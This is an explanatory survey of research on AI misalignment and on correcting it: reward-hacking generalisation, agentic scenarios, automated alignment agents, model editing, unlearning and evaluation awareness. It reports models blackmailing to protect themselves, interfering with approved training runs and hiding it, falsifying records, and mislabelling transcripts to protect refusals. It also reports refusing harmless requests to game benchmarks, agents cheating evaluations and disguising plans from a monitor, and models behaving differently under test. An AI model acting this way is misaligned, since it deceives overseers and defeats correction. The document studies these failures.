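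The results were much worse when the researchers mixed the flawed code and the harmless chats in a single training set:

| Flawed code in GPT-4o's training set | Misconduct, ordinary questions | Misconduct, same questions with the Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |

The ordinary questions barely revealed the problem at any mixture up to 90%. The format also brought out misconduct beyond bad code, including harmful advice and extreme opinions.

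Inoculation prompts can become cues for unwanted behaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that made the wrong answers legitimate. The model then behaved well on other questions without the instruction, but when the instruction was included, about 22% of its answers showed misconduct if another model had written the training answers, and about 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a different experiment, even an instruction with the opposite meaning sometimes brought the unwanted behaviour back.

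Explanations in the training data helped here too. The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's wrong trivia answers, with or without that model's written reasoning. When they later repeated the training instruction, the misconduct rate was 3.1% after training with the reasoning and 6.3% after training without it. The reasoning often explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, which may have kept the behaviour from spreading. The experiments were small and used supervised fine-tuning rather than full reinforcement learning, so they don't show how often this happens in commercial training. They suggest that developers should test a correction in settings that resemble the one where the model learned the fault, which is difficult if they don't know which data caused it.

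### The UK reproduction

Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the loophole experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Most of their models learned to exploit the loopholes, but the wider misconduct was inconsistent. On one test, a small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of runs, but it misbehaved in at most 5.5% of cases on the three other tests they list. A second copy, trained with a different random seed, did so in 39% of runs on the first test.

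Some of the apparent misconduct in open models was grading error. The original judging instructions, written with Claude in mind, counted gibberish, confusion and academic discussion as misconduct. Golechha and colleagues replaced them with a stricter standard that required clear signs of harmful intent. They also tried inoculation prompts but did not find the clear benefit that Anthropic had reported.

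Their experiments were about how misconduct arises, not whether safety training in chat removes it, so the 70% figure still depends on one company's models and tests. Kutasov and colleagues' findings about Claude 4 make the figure plausible, but that work comes from the same company.

### New tests in 2026

*From 8B to Frontier* (2026), an independent study, tested 22 models on the original scenarios and on versions in which a model could leak secrets or let someone die. The newest Claude and GPT models misbehaved in 0% to 1% of runs, even when the instructions told them that nobody would review their actions. Other developers' models did much worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, used blackmail in 95% of runs.

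These low scores are less informative than they would have been in 2025. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they could not have read about it, but newer models may have. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified the scenario as a test and described how it was designed to manipulate the model.

The study also found that a model's behavior in one scenario is a poor guide to its behavior in the others. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, never resorted to blackmail but leaked confidential documents in 49% of runs. The effects of a simple correction, adding an instruction not to endanger people, also varied by scenario. In DeepSeek V4 Pro, it cut leaking from 54% to 12%, but blackmail only from 99% to 64%.

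Lynch and colleagues went further and searched for new kinds of failure. They invented situations that agents might meet at work, simulated them with an auditing model, and read the transcripts for misconduct. They then ran selected scenarios 20 times on each of a dozen or so models. In one, an agent at an AI company objects to a training run that its managers have approved. In another, a company founder asks for help in concealing a suspicious payment. In a third, an agent believes that its company has published a misleading safety result. The table shows how many of the 20 runs included misconduct:

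| Model | Interfered with the training run | Falsified company records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 |

Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had scored 0% on blackmail in *From 8B to Frontier*. Some of the new failures were more serious than others. The Claude and GPT models that interfered with the training run told the team what they had done, but Gemini hid its interference in 11 of its 19 cases. The third scenario also led to a subtler problem. Claude Opus 4.5 could not contact outsiders itself, so it gave evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a question, which she posted in a chat channel shared with researchers from other organisations.

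In a fourth case study, the models acted as judges. They read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, and had to say whether it had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no. When the prompt said that developers would use this answer to train such refusals away, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said that developers would instead penalise transcripts labelled as obedient, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label 11.1% of the time under the first prompt. A stricter definition of obedience greatly reduced the errors, although several Claude models then often declined to answer.

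In the blackmail scenario, a model misbehaves to protect itself or its goal, but in three of the four new case studies, models broke rules because they had moral objections. A correction aimed at selfish misconduct might not prevent this, and training that emphasises ethical reasoning could conceivably encourage it. Lynch and colleagues did not test that possibility. They also chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the difference between Claude and GPT-5.5 as judges may not hold for other subjects.

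One clear failure shows that a good score on the 2025 scenarios doesn't rule out other misconduct. But the table doesn't show how often misconduct would happen in real use, because the researchers kept the scenarios that produced striking failures and often adjusted the details to the model they were working with. Choosing the most damaging of many scenarios makes a model look worse than it is, just as choosing the best of many scores makes it look better. Running each scenario 20 times reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove this bias. A model may also have a low count only because nobody looked for the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

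Twenty runs are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. A count of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 16% in that scenario, and Gemini's 11 hidden interventions are consistent with a rate anywhere from 34% to 74%. To estimate a rate for real use, researchers would also need to know how often agents face such situations and whether they behave the same way outside a simulation. Lynch and colleagues propose fixed scenarios that all developers can share. These would make comparisons between models fairer but would not provide that information.

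## Optimising one safety benchmark or several

When Anthropic trained Sonnet 4 on scenarios that resembled its blackmail test, the model improved on the test but not in the wider audit. Developers might avoid such narrow corrections by optimising several different tests of the same fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try both approaches on small language models. When the agents optimised one benchmark, their corrections barely improved results on others, on average. When they optimised three to five, their best corrections also improved results on a hidden benchmark for all ten faults.

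### The agents' task

The ten faults included sycophancy, deception, hallucination and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, Chen and colleagues chose a model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters that clearly had it, and gave five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to correct it. Each copy read earlier research and the other copies' results, then wrote a program to train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A monitoring model rejected programs that used benchmark data or took answers from a stronger model. A separate program scored the trained model, and then the copy tried again.

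The agents knew the benchmarks' names, the model's starting score on each and roughly what would raise that score. They never saw the questions, so the model had little chance to memorise them.

One agent worked on a model that could name the capital of Australia but accepted a document that named the wrong city. Training the model to reject such documents could have taught it to contradict anything that came with a question. So the agent built pairs of examples that differed only in whether the statement they contained was true. To decide whether to agree, the model had to check the statement against its own knowledge.

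### Headroom and the geometric mean

Chen and colleagues measured each correction by the headroom it closed, which is the share of the distance between the original score and a perfect score that it gained:

headroom closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the headroom, and one that gets worse has a negative result. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero. Three invented methods show the effect:

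| Method | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even improvement | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Hardly improves C | 90% | 60% | 1% | 50% | 18% |
| Doesn't improve C | 90% | 90% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

An ordinary average would put the method that neglects benchmark C in first place, whereas the geometric mean puts it last.

The geometric mean heavily penalised uneven corrections in one of the sycophancy experiments, where the agents could use only plain supervised fine-tuning. Their best method closed 37.0% of the headroom on one benchmark and 1.1% on another. Its overall score was 4.5%, compared with about 13% for an ordinary average, which implies about 2% on the third benchmark. With no restriction on the training method, the agents reached 67.7% and 33.3% on the same two benchmarks and 26.4% overall, which implies only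 about 8% on the third. A geometric mean therefore discourages uneven corrections but doesn't prevent them.

### Hidden benchmarks

The agents never learned which benchmark would serve as the hidden test. It differed from the known ones in at least one of three ways:

- **Scenario.** For power seeking, the agents optimised the model's choices in some text adventure games, and the hidden test used other games from the same collection.
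- **Domain.** For hallucination, the hidden test used a different dataset, about whether summaries agree with their sources.
- **Format.** Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model is processing, such as a web page. The hidden test for this fault had the model work as an agent with tools.

The hidden tests for power seeking and privacy came from benchmarks that the agents were also optimising, so they could miss shallow generalisation, as the held-out half of MuSR did. The hidden tests for the other eight faults used a new domain, and for two of those faults they also used a new format.

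Chen and colleagues also required each hidden test to probe the same mechanism as the known ones. For example, they treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and studied only lying under pressure. A good score on the hidden tests therefore doesn't show that a correction works on other forms of the fault.

### Petri audits

The researchers also tested the corrected models with Petri, an open-source tool for behavioural audits that Anthropic released in October 2025. An audit has three steps:

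1. A researcher writes a short "seed" instruction that describes the behaviour to look for.
2. An auditor model plans a scenario and talks to the target model, playing the user and simulating any tools. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge model scores the transcript, and researchers read the most worrying ones.

In this study, each seed was an instruction to the auditor to invent new situations for one fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, and it rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (safest) to 10.

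An average Petri score depends on how many of the seeds could bring out the behaviour at all, so the scores are mainly useful for comparisons, as Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used a similar tool of their own to examine how much the auditor and judge affect scores. The target model had the largest effect (0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25) also had substantial effects. Petri passed the same validity checks as their tool. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that giving a Petri auditor a codebase to work with sometimes reduced the misconduct it elicited.

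Chen and colleagues used the same auditor and judge before and after each correction, which makes the comparison fair. But Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles, so the audit could have missed any behaviour that this model tends to overlook.

Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI company.

### Results with one benchmark

Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks mattered by having one team of agents correct prompt injection while optimising a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, which the team had not used, it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, meaning the model became slightly worse on the first and hardly changed on the second.

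A larger experiment covered the refusal of harmful requests. Three teams of eight agents each worked on the same small model, but each team optimised a different benchmark. Together they trained and scored 453 methods. The table shows the median of the agents' best results on the benchmark they were optimising:

| Benchmark optimised | Headroom closed on it |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
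| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

The researchers then measured each team's winning method on three scores the team had not optimised. For all three teams, the average change was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. One score rose and the other two fell.

The paper calls all three scores refusal benchmarks, but one of them is the share of harmless requests the model answers, according to a chart caption in the original version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A correction could therefore improve refusal on another benchmark, make the model less helpful and still average zero across the three. But since only one of the three scores rose, none of the winners can have improved on both of the other safety benchmarks.

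### Refusing harmless requests

If a benchmark contains only harmful requests, a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything, without learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

The rejected methods scored much better on safety. They closed 80.1% of the headroom on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for the accepted methods, and 95.2% on StrongREJECT, compared with 43.1%. In the most extreme case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, while the required minimum was 58%. Without this check, the agents would have had a strong incentive to produce a model that refused almost everything.

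Adding more benchmarks of harmful requests wouldn't solve this problem, since refusing everything would raise all the scores. Developers need a test that penalises refusing harmless requests.

### Results with several benchmarks

When the agents optimised three to five benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. If the corrections had no effect there and each result were a coin toss, this would happen about one time in a thousand. But even a small gain counts as beating the untrained model. On the known benchmarks, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

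Chen and colleagues also chose the leading method with the best hidden benchmark score for each fault and tested it further in a Petri audit. The audit is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark, which they had used to choose the methods. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every fault and conversation length. They also worked when the researchers applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

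The contrast with the single-benchmark runs supports using several benchmarks, but the researchers tested this on only two of the ten faults. They also didn't vary the number of benchmarks step by step, so the study doesn't show how many are enough. Variety may matter more than the number of benchmarks. For deception, the agents optimised three parts of one benchmark, covering different kinds of false statement, and the correction still carried over to a different benchmark.

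The agents also outscored experienced safety researchers. On deception, the researchers' proposals closed 20% of the headroom on average, compared with 85% for the agents across several runs. This is weak evidence of generalisation, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the scores came from the benchmarks that the agents had spent hours optimising.

### Higher scores without better audits

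For two faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking, running 100 conversations for each. Lower scores are safer:

| Method's place in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle brought nearly all of the improvement. For deception, the top method did no better than the middle one, and the bottom method did worse than no training, even though it had slightly improved scores on every known benchmark.

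The researchers suggest three possible explanations. Beyond a certain point, there may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks. Models this small may have been unable to become much safer with half an hour of training. Or the audit results may have kept improving, but too slowly to detect with four methods per fault. The margins of error for the middle and top deception methods were about 0.6 points either way, so a modest difference between them could have gone unnoticed.

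The deception gain in the audit was also modest. In the main run, the best method closed 82% of the headroom on the known benchmarks. The top method in the audit moved the score from 7.5 to 5.7, only about 28% of the way to the safest possible score of 1. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the audit scores the worst moment of a conversation in which the auditor is actively trying to provoke the fault. Even so, it would be too optimistic to conclude from the 82% that most of the deception was gone.

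Two further runs accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. For sycophancy, the new winner scored higher than the original winner on the known benchmarks but did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the new winner had about the same benchmark score as the original but did far better in the audit. Underspecification is therefore a smaller problem with several benchmarks than with one, but methods with similar scores can still behave very differently in new situations.

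### Optimising the audit itself

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues used Petri as the target. Twelve agents spent a week correcting ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve did the same with a 72-billion-parameter model. The overall score was the geometric mean of the headroom closed on the faults that improved, multiplied by the share of the ten faults that improved. An agent that closed half the headroom on one fault and none on the other nine would therefore score 5 out of 100.

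Refusal was again the easiest way to score well. The best accepted version of the smaller model scored 21.61. A rejected version scored 48.02 and did better on nine of the ten faults, but it refused more harmless requests. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections for this model and 84 of the 90 for the larger one.

The winners barely passed the refusal check, by 0.001 points for the larger model. Agents that submit hundreds of versions can overfit this check too.

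The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the headroom in the Petri audit, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full safety training, reached 72%. Sonnet had spent 60 hours optimising for this audit, so Petri was no longer an independent test in these experiments, and the similar scores don't show that the two versions would behave equally well elsewhere.

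### Side effects and scale

The study checked general abilities with multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions. IFEval scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. For reward hacking, the mathematics score fell too, by 10 points.

All these methods passed because the check rejected a method only if the 95% confidence intervals before and after training didn't overlap. With 200 IFEval prompts, the check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. But scores fell in all ten cases, which is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic's summary overstates the result when it says that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". The later version of the paper says only that the methods "largely" preserved capabilities.

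The models in the main experiments were also much smaller than leading commercial ones, and the researchers didn't test whether the corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They studied well-known faults that already had benchmarks, but a rare or newly discovered fault may have no benchmark for the agents to optimise.

### Cheating by the agents

The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which exploits the same bias as picking the best of many versions. In ten cases, an agent created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category.

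One agent knew what the test questions looked like even though they were hidden from it. It planned to put a false belief in the user's question, noted that this was "exactly what the sycophancy_eval does", and considered how to present the approach as a general technique.

Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three of its ranking, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became a reported result. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder might manipulate the evaluation or overfit the hidden data.

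## Repairs of single facts, biases and hazardous knowledge

Sycophancy and deception can appear in almost any conversation, while other faults seem much narrower. A model may name the wrong founder of a company, associate nursing with women, or contain information that its developers want to keep from users. Developers can target a correction at that one fault and test it with a few direct questions. But a model's knowledge is interconnected, so the corrected model can pass the test while related behaviour stays the same or gets worse.

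### Editing a fact

Model editing means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Developers can fine-tune the model on a sentence stating the new fact, or use a method such as ROME, which makes a small, calculated change in a layer where the model appears to look up facts about the subject.

*Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft. (Researchers often use false facts because the model can't already know them.) When asked who founded Microsoft, the edited model names Jobs. But when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, it also replies "Steve Jobs".

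The researchers measured how common this is by using ROME on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. After editing, the model rated the new answer as more probable than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and rewording the question made almost no difference. They then used questions to which the new answer would be wrong. The table shows how often the model rated the correct answer as more probable than the edited-in one:

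| Type of question | Example | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of the edit | Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend? | 94% | 35% |
| Same subject | When was Microsoft founded? | 80% | 7% |
| Same relation | Who is the founder of Amazon? | 84% | 80% |

The last row barely changed, so the model had not learned to credit Jobs with every company. It had learned something closer to "when Microsoft comes up, say Steve Jobs", which fits the edit as well as the intended rule does. The edit also had some of the intended effect, since the average probability of the correct answer on questions about consequences rose from 5% to 18%. But on the same questions, the average probability of the edited-in answer rose from 0.3% to 41%.

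When Zhang and colleagues added paraphrases of the new fact to the training data, overfitting got worse, perhaps because the model learned to give the new answer however the question was worded. Adding other facts about the same subject, such as the location of Microsoft's headquarters, reduced it. The researchers' own remedy trains the edited model to process a question as the original model would if the new fact were in its prompt. This raised the figure for consequences from 35% to 70%, but the figure for other questions about the same subject rose only from 7% to 28%.

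Even the near-perfect recall scores can overstate how well an edit worked. In the usual test, software feeds the model the correct answer word by word and checks whether it predicts each next word, then cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, instead let edited models answer freely. Across six methods on Llama 2, average success fell from about 96% to 38.5%, with individual methods scoring between 1.2% and 61.1%. The lowest-scoring method had scored 98% on the usual test. Models edited with it often gave the right answer and then added false information, which the usual test would have cut off.

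### The consequences of an edit

If the footballer Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league and country of residence change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these changes ripple effects and introduces a benchmark for them. The benchmark checks whether an edited model draws logical conclusions from the new fact, combines it with other facts, applies it to the subject's other names, and leaves unrelated facts unchanged.

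The researchers scored only edits that had worked, and only questions about facts that the model had known beforehand. Average accuracy was still just 38% to 66%. The models almost always applied the edit to the subject's other names, but did much worse on logical conclusions and combinations. When ROME failed on the three models examined, the model kept its old answer in only 21% to 27% of cases. In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text or avoided the question.

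The researchers got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and began each prompt with the new fact, introduced by "Imagine that". On a small Llama model, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could evidently work out many of the fact's consequences when the prompt stated it, so the problem lay largely in how the edit had stored the fact.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) traces the problem inside the model. Suppose an edit teaches a model that a woman is a citizen of Japan, and a user asks who her country's head of state is. The model has to identify the country and then recall its head of state. After fine-tuning, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts, and they already knew 86% to 91% of the second facts, such as who Japan's head of state is. But when they had to answer without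 writing out their reasoning, they got only about 30% of such questions right, compared with just over half when the questions relied on their original facts.

A standard test would largely have failed to detect the habit Zhang and colleagues found, repeating the newly taught answer. In 241 of the test's 300 cases for one model, the newly taught word was the correct answer, as when a question about someone else leads to the edited fact. Fine-tuned models got 81% to 89% of those cases right, and the habit would raise the score on them.

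A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Shi found that the second step starts using the country in the middle layers. Fine-tuning mainly changed the model's final output. In one model, at the layer where the second step finishes, the internal state for "her country" was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before the edit. When Shi replaced that state with the model's own representation of the new country, accuracy roughly doubled, to about 55%.

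Shi's remedy trains the model to represent "her country" the way it already represents "Japan". This raised accuracy to between 62% and 71%, higher than with the original facts. However, the models retained only 46% to 66% of their earlier facts of the same kind about other people, compared with 26% to 42% after plain fine-tuning. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) describes writing the fact into several layers instead. This raised accuracy on two-step questions by 15.5 points, to roughly 32%, but made the edits less specific and the text less natural.

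Newer models do better if they can write out their reasoning. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited several models and asked them two-step questions in an ordinary chat. An AI judge scored the replies for agreement with the new fact. Qwen3.5 9B scored 65.8 out of 100 after editing with ROME, up from 6.4. In 81% of its correct answers, the model first stated the new fact and then used it. This turns a two-step question into two simple ones, which is probably why the result looks so much better than Shi's.

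But some overfitting remained. On other questions about the same subject, the edited Qwen model rated the edited-in answer above the correct one 67% of the time. Ye and colleagues tested these questions only in text completion, so the model may do better in chat. They also found that lowering the learning rate, a routine setting, in a method related to ROME reduced overfitting more than adding Zhang and colleagues' remedy did. How badly an edit overfits can therefore depend on details that don't affect whether the model learns the new fact.

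### Bias that remains after correction

Word embeddings give similar vectors (lists of numbers) to words that people use in similar ways. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the gender bias of a word w as

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

One correction for gender bias in word embeddings removes the component of a word's vector that points towards "he" rather than "she". It is applied to every word that isn't inherently about gender, so "nurse" ends up no closer to "she" than to "he". In 2018, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings that confine most of the gender information to one number, which users can then discard.

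Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked at what the corrections had left in place. "Nurse" was no longer especially close to "she", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The researchers had software sort the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias into two groups by similarity, without telling it anything about gender. They also trained a classifier to predict the original bias of 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time:

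| Method | Sorting, before and after correction | Classifier, before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9%, 92.5% | 98.3%, 88.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100%, 85.6% | 98.7%, 96.5% |

The corrections removed the quantity that defined the bias but left most of the distances between words unchanged. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a system for screening CVs could still learn from these distances to favour men. They didn't test such a system, so their results show that the gender information is still available but don't measure how much harm it does. Some of this information may be hard to remove without losing meaning, since words like "nurse" and "caregiver" also describe similar work.

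Corrections to language models can shift bias as well as hide it. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models and measured bias about gender, profession, religion and race. Reducing one kind often affected the others, sometimes for the worse. A developer who tested only the targeted kind would have missed this. The study used a single benchmark of short texts, so even the targeted gains may not appear on other tests.

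In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), researchers removed stereotypes from training text and fine-tuned three models on the result. The text became measurably less biased, but the effect on the models varied considerably across bias benchmarks. Much of the apparent improvement may have come from fine-tuning on any text at all. To isolate the effect of the correction, developers need to fine-tune a second copy of the model on the uncorrected text.

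### Removing knowledge

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned something, such as private data, copyrighted text or hazardous technical knowledge. The usual tests check whether the model still gives the answer. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", argues that such tests favour methods that merely block the answer.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test of whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them. They had the model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of major events, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event barely helps in guessing the year of another, so if the model recovers the facts it wasn't retrained on, they must still have been in its weights.

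For knowledge from pretraining, retraining brought the unlearned models back to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods when the settings preserved the model's other abilities. For invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, two of the methods kept recovery below 35%, not far above guessing on four-option questions. The birthdays were only one dataset, but facts that a model learned late may be easier to remove, so benchmarks that add and then remove invented facts can make a method look better than it is.

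Retraining can bring back unlearned knowledge even when the retraining text doesn't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that similar sentence structure matters more for this than a similar topic. Sometimes asking a different question is enough to reveal the knowledge, without any retraining. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that models often revealed more unlearned knowledge on questions that required several steps than on direct ones. As with fact editing, the correction worked best on direct questions.

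The result of an unlearning test can also depend on the language used. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, had a Llama 3 model unlearn facts about fictional authors in English. A model passes their test if its answers are statistically hard to distinguish from those of a model that never saw the facts. The Llama model passed in English, Spanish, Italian, and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. Bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of the Hindi translations they checked, so translation errors are unlikely to explain the failure.

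But failing this test doesn't prove that the model retains the facts. One of the other methods that Lizzo and Heck list also failed, because it left the model useless, and a broken model doesn't resemble one that was never trained on the facts. Their result shows only that a pass in one language doesn't guarantee a pass in another, not that someone could extract the facts in Hindi.

*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched everything an AI agent produced for invented personal data, including its reasoning, its summaries and the results of its tool calls. In one case, a filter removed a date of birth from the agent's answer but not from a database result in the agent's records. When the data was in the prompt or a document store, agents leaked it on 22% to 86% of queries. However, changing a model's weights can't delete a database record, and a date in the agent's records is a leak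 only if someone unauthorized can read them.

More worryingly, none of the 20 published unlearning methods that Yu and colleagues tested demonstrably removed data from a model's weights. One model that had learned to refuse resisted every extraction attempt, but the researchers couldn't confirm that the data was gone. A model that learns to refuse known phrasings of a request can still answer other phrasings.

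Newer methods have made some progress. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) presents a method that also targets traces in the model's internal states. After brief retraining on some of the removed news text, models treated with this method recalled 61% less of the text word for word than models treated with an earlier method designed to resist retraining. On questions about the content, the reduction was only 19%.

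### When a narrow repair is enough

Sometimes developers only want a narrow repair. If a company's chatbot gives out an old phone number, it needs to give the new one but doesn't need to learn anything more general. As with narrow safety faults, this is reasonable as long as the fault is no broader than what the test covers.

Cohen and colleagues measure the severity of an edit to a fact by the number of other facts it affects. Adding a sibling for the musician Prince changes little else, whereas moving Rome from Italy to France would change which country the Colosseum is in, the language spoken in the city and many other facts. Edits to well-known subjects tend to be more severe. When GPT-J was edited with a method called ROME, it drew the right logical conclusions 54% of the time after edits to randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5% of the time after edits to popular ones.

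Even the phone number needs more than one test question, because customers will ask for it in different words and perhaps different languages, and the chatbot shouldn't recite it when they ask about opening hours. ROME did worst on questions like the one about opening hours, so putting the number in the chatbot's standing prompt may be safer than editing the weights. Small repairs can also interfere with each other. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, average success fell to about 10%.

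How thorough unlearning needs to be depends on who might try to recover the knowledge. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. Blocking the answer could therefore be enough in a chatbot that users can't retrain, if the tests cover the ways they can ask. It isn't enough if the company has promised to erase a person's data, or if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model. Similarly, the correction to word embeddings is adequate if the only concern is how close "nurse" is to "she", but not if a hiring system will use the rest of the vector.

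## Systems that recognise when they are being tested

Narrow repairs usually fail because a new case differs from the test in subject or wording. A correction can also fail on a case with the same subject and similar wording if the model has learned to behave well only in situations that look like tests.

Invented scenarios often share features that are rare in real work. For example, incriminating emails turn up at a convenient moment, or logging stops for maintenance just before an audit. If developers generate training and test scenarios the same way, both sets will contain such features. Training then reinforces good conduct only when these features are present, so the model may not learn to behave the same way without them. New test scenarios from the same source won't expose the problem, because they have the features too.

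If a model takes a share p of cases for tests, misbehaves at rate a in those cases and at rate b in the others, then

overall misconduct = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 20% of tempting situations. After a correction, it never misbehaves when it classifies a situation as a test, and otherwise behaves as before. If it recognises 95% of the test scenarios, measured misconduct falls from 20% to 1%. If it misclassifies 2% of real situations as tests, misconduct in real use falls only to 19.6%.

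Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sometimes a model writes in its reasoning or answer that a scenario looks like a test. It can also recognise a test without mentioning it, leaving signs only in its internal activity. In both cases, the recognition affects the score only if it changes what the model does. To find out whether it does, researchers have to strengthen or weaken the recognition and see how the model's behaviour changes.

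Counting the times a model says it is being tested therefore gives only a minimum for how often it recognises a test. In the passage about Claude Haiku 4.5 that Willison quotes, Anthropic says that its honeypot tests were many similar variants of three scenarios. A model that openly identified many of them as tests had probably recognised the others too.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

The system card for Sonnet 4.5 includes findings from two outside organisations that tested an early version of the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI systems, found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. But when AISI asked the models directly to tell tests from real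 use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models, which suggests that it had become much more likely to mention tests without getting better at recognising them.

Some of the tests were easy to spot. In one, a simulated user kept stating a strong political opinion and switching to the opposite one as soon as Claude engaged with it. Claude replied that people don't change their minds that way.

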